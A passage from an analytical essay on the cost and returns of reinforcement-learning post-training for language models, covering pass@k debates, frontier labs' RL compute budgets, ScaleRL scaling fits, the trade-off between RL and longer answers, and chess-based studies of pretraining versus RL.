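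A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence for the recipe that produced it, and every 32-billion-parameter model in the table is a Qwen. Correct rewards may still be useful, and the trained models may still be better at the test, but the same recipe will probably give different results on other models. In the Berkeley study, Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a model from Google's open Gemma family on identical mathematics problems, and the two models' performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

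### Did training create the ability or bring it out?

Because a thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesized that the model had seen so much reasoning during pretraining that it already had the ability, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states this more firmly, treating the s1 result as showing that the ability is latent in pretrained weights.

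Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. Alibaba had improved the pretraining data between the two models, particularly in mathematics and code, so the result fits the hypothesis well. But the two models had also already received different post-training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

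Imitation, though, cannot show what RL does. Yu and colleagues came to the opposite view from watching their own training run. Their model almost never went back to check a step early in training but clearly did so later, and they concluded that RL had gradually given rise to "entirely new modes of reasoning". However, a behavior that looks absent may only be rare, and finding out requires sampling the base model many more times.

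*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL while increasing the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them.

Training can make a model better at one attempt and worse at a thousand. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 15.5% to 47.5%, while pass@1,024 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. On this account, RL shifts the model toward approaches that usually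 work and away from others that some problems require.

Pass@k has a weakness on a test like AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because blind guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Models don't guess blindly, but a correct answer at very large k is poor evidence of correct reasoning unless someone has checked the reasoning.

*ProRL* (2025) is evidence against the general claim. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and found that it could solve problems its starting model failed even with many attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest.

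Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one study in October 2026. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose while pass@1,024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding some programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of change on one programming test.

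They then used a language model to sort answers to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers per question from each model. A clever shortcut and a search through every case, for example, counted as different strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search.

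That 12.7% may not be new ability, because 16 samples can miss strategies the base model already has. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues themselves show mathematically that RL can widen coverage without adding any strategy. For example, a base model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024). If training raises the success rate to once in 500, pass@1,024 rises to 87%, even though the model uses only strategies it already had.

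The evidence that RL does more than sharpen abilities the base model already has is strongest on tasks with many steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained models to act over several turns in four settings, including programming and database queries. The RL models beat their base models at every k tested. Their advantage came from recovering after mistakes, not from making each action better. In identical situations in the programming task, the RL model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it made the better next move 67.3% of the time and finished the task in 38.5% of cases, against 22.9% for the base model. With few turns allowed, there was little room for recovery, and the lead shrank or reversed.

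Zhu and colleagues also checked how likely the base model would have been to take the RL model's actions. The base model assigned those actions, taken individually, nearly the same probability as its own, but the RL model gave whole successful sequences far higher probability than the base model did. If each of 30 steps goes right 80% of the time, all 30 go right about once in 800 attempts. A base model can therefore be capable of every step in a task and still almost never complete it. For a buyer, the reliable version has a new ability, though whether to call it that is partly a matter of words.

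### What the dispute implies for cost

If post-training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, most of the value lies in strong weights. Hu and colleagues illustrate this most clearly. They ran the same recipe on four sizes of Qwen2.5, and AIME scores rose from 1.0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.5% at 1.5 billion, 17.9% at 7 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion. A less-resourced actor gains more by waiting for better free weights than by improving its recipe. It can improve its models cheaply with each new release of open weights, but the developers who release them determine how far it can go.

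If long RL creates new capabilities, a model's final abilities depend on the compute used for RL as well as on the weights it started from. An actor without that compute would have to copy those capabilities from a model whose developer had paid for the training.

A capability already in the base model can still be expensive to bring out. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to produce a success that RL can reinforce. The Berkeley run cost about 0.7 cents per answer at $2.74 an hour, including updates. At that price and V3-Base's 15.6% success rate on AIME, a correct answer costs less than 5 cents. Each correct answer to a problem would cost $7 if the model succeeded once in a thousand attempts, and $700 if it succeeded once in a hundred thousand. The cheap replications of 2025 either worked on problems with success rates near 15.6% or skipped the search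 by training on a teacher model's answers.

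## How reinforcement-learning budgets grew at the frontier labs

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI, which quotes the passage, cautions that the $0.1 million and $1 million figures may be hypothetical.

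### From o1 to o3

The best-documented increase in RL compute is OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3. The figure comes from a chart of AIME scores against training compute that OpenAI showed when it presented o3. The presenters didn't explain the compute axis, but Epoch AI thinks it almost certainly counts RL compute alone. The chart shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the axis measured all training compute. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1.

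The chart gives a ratio and no absolute amount. xAI likewise advertised a large increase in RL from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, without giving a FLOP count. To get a sense of scale, Epoch AI turned in May 2025 to three reasoning models whose developers had said more:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate of RL compute | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
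| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |

Microsoft ran only 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 answers per problem. At roughly 10,000 tokens per answer, that is about 460 million tokens. But Microsoft and Nvidia had both first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' models (o3-mini and R1 respectively), so their RL compute is a poor guide to how much o1 or o3 needed.

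Epoch AI's estimate that R1's RL training used 6 × 10²³ FLOP was too high. Epoch AI made it before DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, and assumed that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens during RL, at a cost of around $1 million. DeepSeek's later figures imply that R1-Zero wrote at most about a tenth as many tokens. If R1-Zero's maximum FLOP is scaled up to include the GPU-hours for R1 itself, the total is about 1.1 × 10²³, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. Even at their full 16-bit speed, DeepSeek's chips could not have performed 6 × 10²³ operations in the published hours. Nvidia's run took 140,000 H100-hours, or about $280,000 at $2 an hour, which is very close to DeepSeek's total.

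### Why tenfold jumps had to end

Epoch AI was mainly interested in how long the growth could last. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, while the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. A company can't use more compute for RL than its chips provide, so RL compute would catch up with the largest runs, and its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year.

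The date of the collision depends on the size of the gap. If R is the compute of current RL runs, F that of the largest training runs, and RL grows tenfold every m months, the time in years until they meet is:

t = log₁₀(F ÷ R) ÷ (12/m − log₁₀ 4)

Epoch AI put F at more than 10²⁶ FLOP and m at three to five months. With F = 10²⁶, Epoch's figure of 6 × 10²³ for R, and m = 4, the answer is 11 months. With the lower figure for R1, it is 15 months. A fivefold error in R therefore moves the date by only about four months, so the forecast of "perhaps within a year" still holds reasonably well. Increasing m has a larger effect, and with m = 12 and the lower figure, the answer is more than seven years.

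Epoch AI gave several reasons why growth might stall earlier. Developers might run out of suitable problems, and RL on mathematics and code might not carry over to less well-defined tasks. The search for good problems and rewards might also cost far more than the final run. Better data and algorithms could still keep models improving after compute growth slowed.

### What happened after the forecast

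In June 2025, shortly after the forecast, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, still described the labs' RL spending as generally small, especially next to pretraining. But in January 2026, SemiAnalysis claimed in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, a year and a half of progress at OpenAI came from post-training, mostly from more RL.

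In November 2026 OpenAI released internal measurements that fit this account. They show perplexity, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. The evidence is limited because models that split text into tokens differently are hard to compare, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.

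The same data show pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onward, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's 2026 models therefore improved through both kinds of training, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5% as much compute as pretraining when the model came out. They say Google did more post-training for Gemini 3, but still little compared with its rivals. A lab could evidently stay near the frontier in 2025 with a modest RL budget, provided it kept improving its pretraining, as Google did.

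Orders for training data shifted toward RL, as OpenAI's compute did. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a product head at the data company Scale AI as saying that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Scale AI sells RL environments, so it has an interest in the trend, and its figures measure its contracts rather than the compute used for RL.

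### The estimate of 55%

In a November 2026 talk, Lambert showed a SemiAnalysis chart of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute. On the chart, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates, and the last one had not ended when Lambert gave his talk.

Lambert took the chart from OfficeChai, a news site that credits it to SemiAnalysis, and his slide gives no method. SemiAnalysis sells a "Tokenomics Model" that estimates the compute requirements of the labs' businesses each quarter. The chart may come from that model, though this is a guess. A SemiAnalysis employee said in a talk published by InfoQ that the firm's core business is selling research subscriptions to investors and industry. This presumably gives the firm a reason to be accurate, but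 outsiders would have to pay for the details they need to check its numbers.

In SemiAnalysis's estimate, pretraining, post-training and RL add up to 62% of the two labs' compute at the end of 2026, which leaves 38% for serving customers and everything else. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing allows a rough check of that split. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. After allowing for free users, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That is close to SemiAnalysis's 62%, but it covers one lab and an earlier period, and it includes internal use.

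The filing doesn't show the split between pretraining and RL. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them. From the filing alone, its RL spending in those six months could have been anything up to about $6.6 billion.

### What the shares come to in dollars

Converting the percentages into dollars requires the two labs' total spending on compute. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Multiplying capacity by a yearly price per gigawatt gives an estimate of spending. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt per year in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute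 in 2025. OpenAI's capacity averaged roughly 1.25 gigawatts that year, which implies $12.8 billion per gigawatt, so Patel's range looks about right.

OpenAI's capacity was tripling over 2024, so we assume it averaged 0.23 gigawatts in the first quarter. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's. At $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt-year, the two labs together would have spent $0.8 billion to $1.05 billion that quarter.

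There are two ways to estimate what OpenAI and Anthropic will together spend on compute in the last quarter of 2026. The first starts from reported spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and the total of about $9 billion is consistent with the $8.95 billion in the filing. If neither company's quarterly spending grows further, they will spend $18.5 billion together, which is probably too low. The second way starts from third-party forecasts that each lab will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. At the top of both ranges, 12 gigawatts at $13 billion each a year would cost $39 billion a quarter. That is too high for the whole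 quarter, because some of those chips will only have arrived in December.

Applying SemiAnalysis's shares, and assuming that a given share of compute costs the same share of the money, gives these figures for the two labs combined:

| Per quarter | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $0.8–1.05 billion | $18.5–39 billion |
| Post-training and RL | $40–52 million | $10–21 billion |
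| Pretraining | $540–700 million | $1.3–2.7 billion |

Pretraining spending rises by a factor of roughly two to five in this table, even though its share of the total falls by nine-tenths. The labs bought far more chips and used most of the new ones for RL.

Spending on post-training and RL grows by a factor of 200 to 540 over two and three-quarter years, or about seven- to tenfold a year. Computing grows somewhat faster than spending because chips improve, and Epoch AI puts the historical gain in computing per dollar at about 30% a year. This growth is very fast, but far below the thousandfold a year that repeated o1-to-o3 jumps would have required. Epoch AI's forecast looks right on this point, as far as company-wide figures can test a claim about single training runs. RL also has little room left to grow faster than the total, because its share is already 55% and so can't double.

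These sums leave out the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve the labs' models to their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is debatable whether to count them, because the labs earn part of the revenue but may not be able to redirect the chips to research. Counting them would raise total compute by roughly a quarter and lower RL's share of it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). If both quadruple their computing power in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, 55% of their combined total would be about 6.5 million H100-equivalents. That many chips could supply the 147,000 GPU-hours that went into DeepSeek-R1 in less than a minute and a half.

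### What a single model costs

The figure of $10 billion to $21 billion a quarter covers all the spending that two companies classify as post-training and RL. It should include experiments as well as the final runs behind several products, and no developer spends that much on one model's RL run.

Denain and Wu found that OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research compute budget on final training runs in 2024. If each lab accounts for half of the combined figure and the same tenth applies to RL, final RL runs would cost each lab $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion a quarter, perhaps spread over several models. This is in line with Amodei's "hundreds of millions and billions", and even the low end is about 1,700 times DeepSeek's $294,000. But the tenth comes from a period when pretraining took most of the compute, and final runs may take a quite different share of RL spending. I would not be surprised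 if the estimate were off by a factor of five.

OpenAI has confirmed its capacity in gigawatts and its planned spending for 2026, and Anthropic has confirmed its compute bill and the cost of serving customers. Neither company separates RL from pretraining in these disclosures. SemiAnalysis is therefore the only source for the 55% figure, and the absolute amount of RL compute used for o1, o3 and their successors is still unknown.

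A group with little money doesn't need to match these budgets to use open weights, but it does compete with the labs for chips. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight chip supply in 2026 and of a roughly 30% rise in the price of a GPU-hour. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (August 2026) describes the two labs as on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. A small team would then pay more to run even a post-training recipe that hadn't changed since 2025.

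## What additional reinforcement-learning compute buys

If a lab spends a thousand times as much on RL as a university group, the size of its lead depends on how much each further increase in compute improves the model. Several researchers have tried to measure this since October 2025. For one model trained on one set of problems, the gains shrink quickly, which favors the smaller spender. But a lab can escape those diminishing returns by moving to new problems or a better base model.

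### The ceiling and the midpoint

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this question, including one run that took 100,000. They used Nvidia GB200s, which are newer and faster than H100s. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer each of the 1,000 test problems 16 times.

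The average score on the held-back problems followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

- C is the RL compute spent so far, and R is the share of answers that are correct at that point.
- R0 is the score at the start of RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. The most RL can add is therefore A − R0.
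- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is. With a higher B, more of the gain arrives close to the midpoint.

The last fraction in the formula is the share of the possible gain that the model has made. Here it is for B = 1, which makes the arithmetic easy, and for B = 1.9, which is close to what Khatri and colleagues found for their standard recipe:

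| Compute | Share of possible gain, B = 1 | Share of possible gain, B = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × Cmid | 9% | 1% |
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × Cmid | 91% | 99% |
| 100 × Cmid | 99% | nearly 100% |

With B = 1, extending a run from 10 to 100 times Cmid takes nine times as much compute as the run had already used and adds 8% of the possible gain.

The curve describes only part of a run, because Khatri and colleagues leave out of their fits roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the curve closely matched the scores over the next 50,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve everything, but its scores were leveling off near 65%.

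### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe much like GRPO and changed one thing at a time, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per test. Two of these changes raised the performance ceiling a lot.

One change increased numerical precision. The machines that generate answers and the machines that update the weights run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, and small errors in them can disrupt the update. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic on both sets of machines raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

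The other was the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates. DAPO's version drops a token from the update once its probability has moved past the clipping limit. CISPO, which MiniMax introduced, keeps every token and caps only its weight, which gave a much higher ceiling. Within DAPO's version, the ceiling rose and then fell as the team raised the upper clipping limit.

Leaving out groups of answers that were all right or all wrong raised the ceiling by a smaller amount, as did dropping a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Changing how the advantages were scaled made hardly any difference. Letting some machines keep generating answers while others updated the weights mostly saved time.

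The team then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceiling hardly moved, and all the variants came within 0.02 of one another. Khatri and colleagues would expect about that much variation from chance, based on three runs of the same recipe. The removals mainly affected efficiency. For example, going back to DAPO's loss lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

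The same choice can therefore look decisive in one test and minor in the other. The most likely explanation is that the parts of the recipe compensate for one another. If the loss function already tolerates numerical errors, the precision fix helps less. The fix still helped when the team trained a larger model. A group that copies ScaleRL can probably get one detail wrong without much harm, but its run may fail if it gets most of them wrong. The team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

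Scaling up training raised the ceiling more dependably. The last column of this table, calculated from the fitted values, gives the compute needed to reach 90% of the possible gain.

| Setup | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | 90% of the gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 8,000 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 36,000 |
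| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 40,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 16,000 |

Longer answers and larger batches each raise the ceiling by 3.5 points, but getting most of the way there takes four to five times as much compute. Both look worse than the standard setup at small compute budgets, so a team that tests them only at that scale may wrongly reject them. Changing the number of answers per problem made little difference when the total number of answers stayed the same.

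The larger model, Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. Scout is an open-weight model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters, so a less-resourced actor can get this improvement by downloading different weights, although running them takes more memory.

### A rival with a tenth of the compute

These fits allow a rough comparison between a leader with 100,000 GPU-hours and a follower with 10,000, both training the 8-billion-parameter model on the same problems. The leader uses large batches and achieves 98% of the gain available under a ceiling of 64.5%. If the follower copies those settings, it achieves only 46% of that gain, because 10,000 hours is slightly less than Cmid. If it uses the standard small batches instead, it achieves 93% of the gain available under a lower ceiling of 61%. For any starting score up to 50%, the follower with small batches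 finishes four to six points behind the leader.

A follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader comes close, finishing four to six points behind. At the H100 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, the follower would pay $27,400 and the leader $274,000, and both would pay more for GB200s. The follower also saves the cost of finding the recipe, because Khatri and colleagues published what they learned from the ScaleRL project, which would have cost at least $1.1 million at the same hourly price.

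But a tenth of the budget isn't always enough to stay close. If the leader has spent only 10 times Cmid, a follower with a tenth of that is at the midpoint and has half the possible gain, while the leader, with B = 1, has 91%. The follower is close behind only when the leader is far into the flat part of the curve. Small models trained on a fixed set of mathematics problems reach that point for tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody outside the frontier labs knows where the labs' much larger runs are on the curve.

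The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together, programming followed its own curve, with a ceiling of 61.5% and a B of only 1.09. It needed about 12,600 GPU-hours to reach 90% of the gain, compared with 8,500 for mathematics in the same run. A lab that adds a new kind of task starts on the steep part of a new curve, and a rival without those tasks can't get the same gains by buying more compute.

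### Trading training compute for longer answers

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord compared RL with the main alternative, letting a finished model write longer answers. He argued that ten times as much RL compute improves a model about as much as three times as many tokens per answer. At that rate, it would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute to match a hundredfold increase in tokens.

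He starts with the chart OpenAI published at the launch of o1. Its two panels plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. In one panel, a hundred times more compute for answering raises the score from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, a hundred times more compute for RL raises it from about 33% to 66%, so the RL line is about half as steep.

The o3 launch chart covers a wider range, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold, or roughly 15 points for every tenfold increase. Ord's figure of 10,000 times more RL compute to go from 20% to 80% is rounded. Read literally, the o1 chart implies about 4,000 times and the o3 chart about 7,000 times, and his argument works equally well with either figure.

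He also compares finished models at different answer lengths. o3, trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1, reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. He also has evidence from outside OpenAI that longer answers help, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AIME scores rise with answer length at the same rate as o1's.

RL was nevertheless a good buy for the labs at first, because it started from so little. If RL takes a fraction r as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r):

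| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

A company with millions of users would gladly pay 9% more for training to avoid tripling the cost of every answer, but paying 5.5 times as much is harder to justify. Ord thought xAI had already reached the third row with Grok 4, because a chart at its launch showed RL and pretraining compute as about equal, and he thought the other leading labs were not far behind. He expected one more jump from a further tenfold increase and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a version dated the following month, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

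His boldest estimate is that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. Each such step took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which he equates with 1,000 times more compute for answering and hence with a million times more RL compute. The figure of 1,000 comes from two earlier estimates, one of them based on board games. An error in either conversion rate changes the result by a large factor, so the millionfold estimate is much less certain than the threefold figure.

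An actor who downloads a model's weights pays for the RL but not the pretraining, so ten times more RL always multiplies its training bill by ten. It never gets the cheap early phase in the table. The Berkeley run on Qwen3-14B cost about $11,500, so ten times as much RL would add $103,500. If Ord's rate holds, the group could get the same improvement by tripling the length of the model's answers, which would add twice what it would otherwise spend on running the model. Longer answers would then be cheaper for anyone who expects to spend less than about $52,000 over the model's lifetime running it at the original answer length, which would include many small groups.

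### How well the exchange rate holds up

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, longer answers often seem a more efficient way to improve its score than more RL. But it considers the evidence about RL thin, because OpenAI's charts have few points and the o1 chart came without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November version includes a labeled copy of the o1 chart, which confirms that both panels cover a hundredfold range, but the small number of points is still a problem.

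The comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence than the training curves because the models differ in more than the amount of RL. OpenAI had better recipes and more varied tasks by the time it trained o3 and GPT-5. It may also have changed the base model, though SemiAnalysis claims that it didn't. These changes don't all help the critics, because if a better recipe produced part of o3's threefold advantage over o1, the extra compute alone was worth less than threefold. Ord says GPT-5's scores fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute, but the actual amount isn't public, so the scores can't confirm the exchange rate.

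Epoch AI also expects better recipes to have made RL more productive since o3. It points to the ScaleRL experiments, in which the improved recipe's score climbed more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. If OpenAI had doubled the slope of its own RL curve, using ten times more RL compute would improve scores about as much as making answers ten times longer, and the disadvantage Ord describes would be gone. It isn't known whether this happened. The ScaleRL runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and slopes from such different experiments are hard to compare. The model in the standard ScaleRL fit needed only about four times more compute to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain, while OpenAI's model needed thousands of times more to go from a score of 20% to 80%. Much of that difference must be due to the setting, because a small model trained on a fixed set of problems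 soon reaches its ceiling, which makes its curve steep and short.

The exchange rate between RL and answer length also doesn't apply where longer answers don't help. RL enables some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any number of tokens, and Epoch AI gives long software tasks as an example. But both sides agree that RL does this largely by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs, so the user pays for both the training and the extra tokens.

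Users may not have to keep paying for long reasoning, though this is disputed. Once a model can solve a problem with a long chain of reasoning, its developer can train a later model on the successful attempts, or train it to reason more briefly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning considerably shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and finds that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Ord himself notes, in support of this view, that reasoning models with their thinking switched off still do better in mathematics and science than their base models. Some of the benefit of RL is therefore in the weights and adds no cost per answer.

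The threefold rate is a fair summary of what OpenAI published about o1 and o3 in mathematics, but it is poor evidence about RL in 2026, when the labs had newer training methods and were applying them to many other kinds of task.

### How pretraining changes the return

We can learn little from ScaleRL about the base model's contribution, because Khatri and colleagues compared only two models. A proper study would require pretraining many models for different lengths of time and then running RL on each, which is too expensive at the scale of a modern language model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

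They trained small language models in the usual three stages. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, the models solved chess puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The team ran RL on four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each at several stages of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Even for a model of 50 million parameters, 2,000 RL steps took about 160 GPU-hours.

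Most of the runs ended long before they reached a ceiling. Shen and colleagues therefore replaced the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which closely approximates its middle part:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref)

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. Cref is a reference amount of RL compute, which the team set at 10²⁰ FLOP, and f gives the score at that amount. Every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, g.

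Better-pretrained models started RL with higher scores and gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and at the highest RL budgets the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99 in magnitude). The slope g, which measures the gain per tenfold increase, had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Model size had a smaller effect on g.

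Better open weights raise what an actor with little money can achieve with a fixed RL budget. But they do the same for a rich rival who starts from equally good weights, and on this straight line a rival with ten times the compute is ahead by exactly g. Since g is larger for better weights, better weights also widen the gap in points, until the rival approaches its ceiling.

Shen and colleagues also asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. They found that nearly all of a small budget should go to pretraining, because RL did little for a weak model. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. They then used their formula to estimate the best division for larger budgets and other model sizes. The estimated RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter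 model becomes the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does.

These shares are for pass@1. When the models had 16 attempts per puzzle, RL improved the larger ones almost not at all, and using the same compute for more pretraining often worked better.

The rising RL share fits the direction the frontier labs have moved, but it doesn't explain how far they went. SemiAnalysis's shares for late 2026 are 55% for post-training and RL and 7% for pretraining. These include experiments and probably reflect chips in use, whereas the chess study counts FLOP. If a chip does a third as much useful computation per hour in RL as in pretraining, a 32% RL share of FLOP becomes 59% of GPU-hours. Even then, RL would take only about one and a half times as many GPU-hours as pretraining, compared with about eight times in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

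The chess results may not apply to language models for more basic reasons. The chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens and have one skill to learn, and a program can check every move. A language model's pretraining has to serve thousands of tasks, many of which can't be checked automatically, so the best way to divide its training compute could be quite different. Labs may also have run short of good text for pretraining, whereas the chess team had plenty of games.

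Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mostly mathematical text, saved it at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and ran SFT and RL on the saved versions. Lower loss again went with higher scores after RL, and longer pretraining went with a steeper slope. This makes it more likely that the general pattern carries over. But the team used only one model size and did not work out the best division of compute, so the percentages come from chess alone.

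### How far the curves extrapolate

On the S-curve, the leader's gains eventually shrink, so others can catch up, including those with small budgets. The straight line implies that every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain forever, which can't be literally true because no score can exceed 100%.

In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues tested both the straight line and the S-curve on the Berkeley runs. They fitted each to the scores from the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model trained on mathematics and programming flattened out, as the S-curve predicts, and the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

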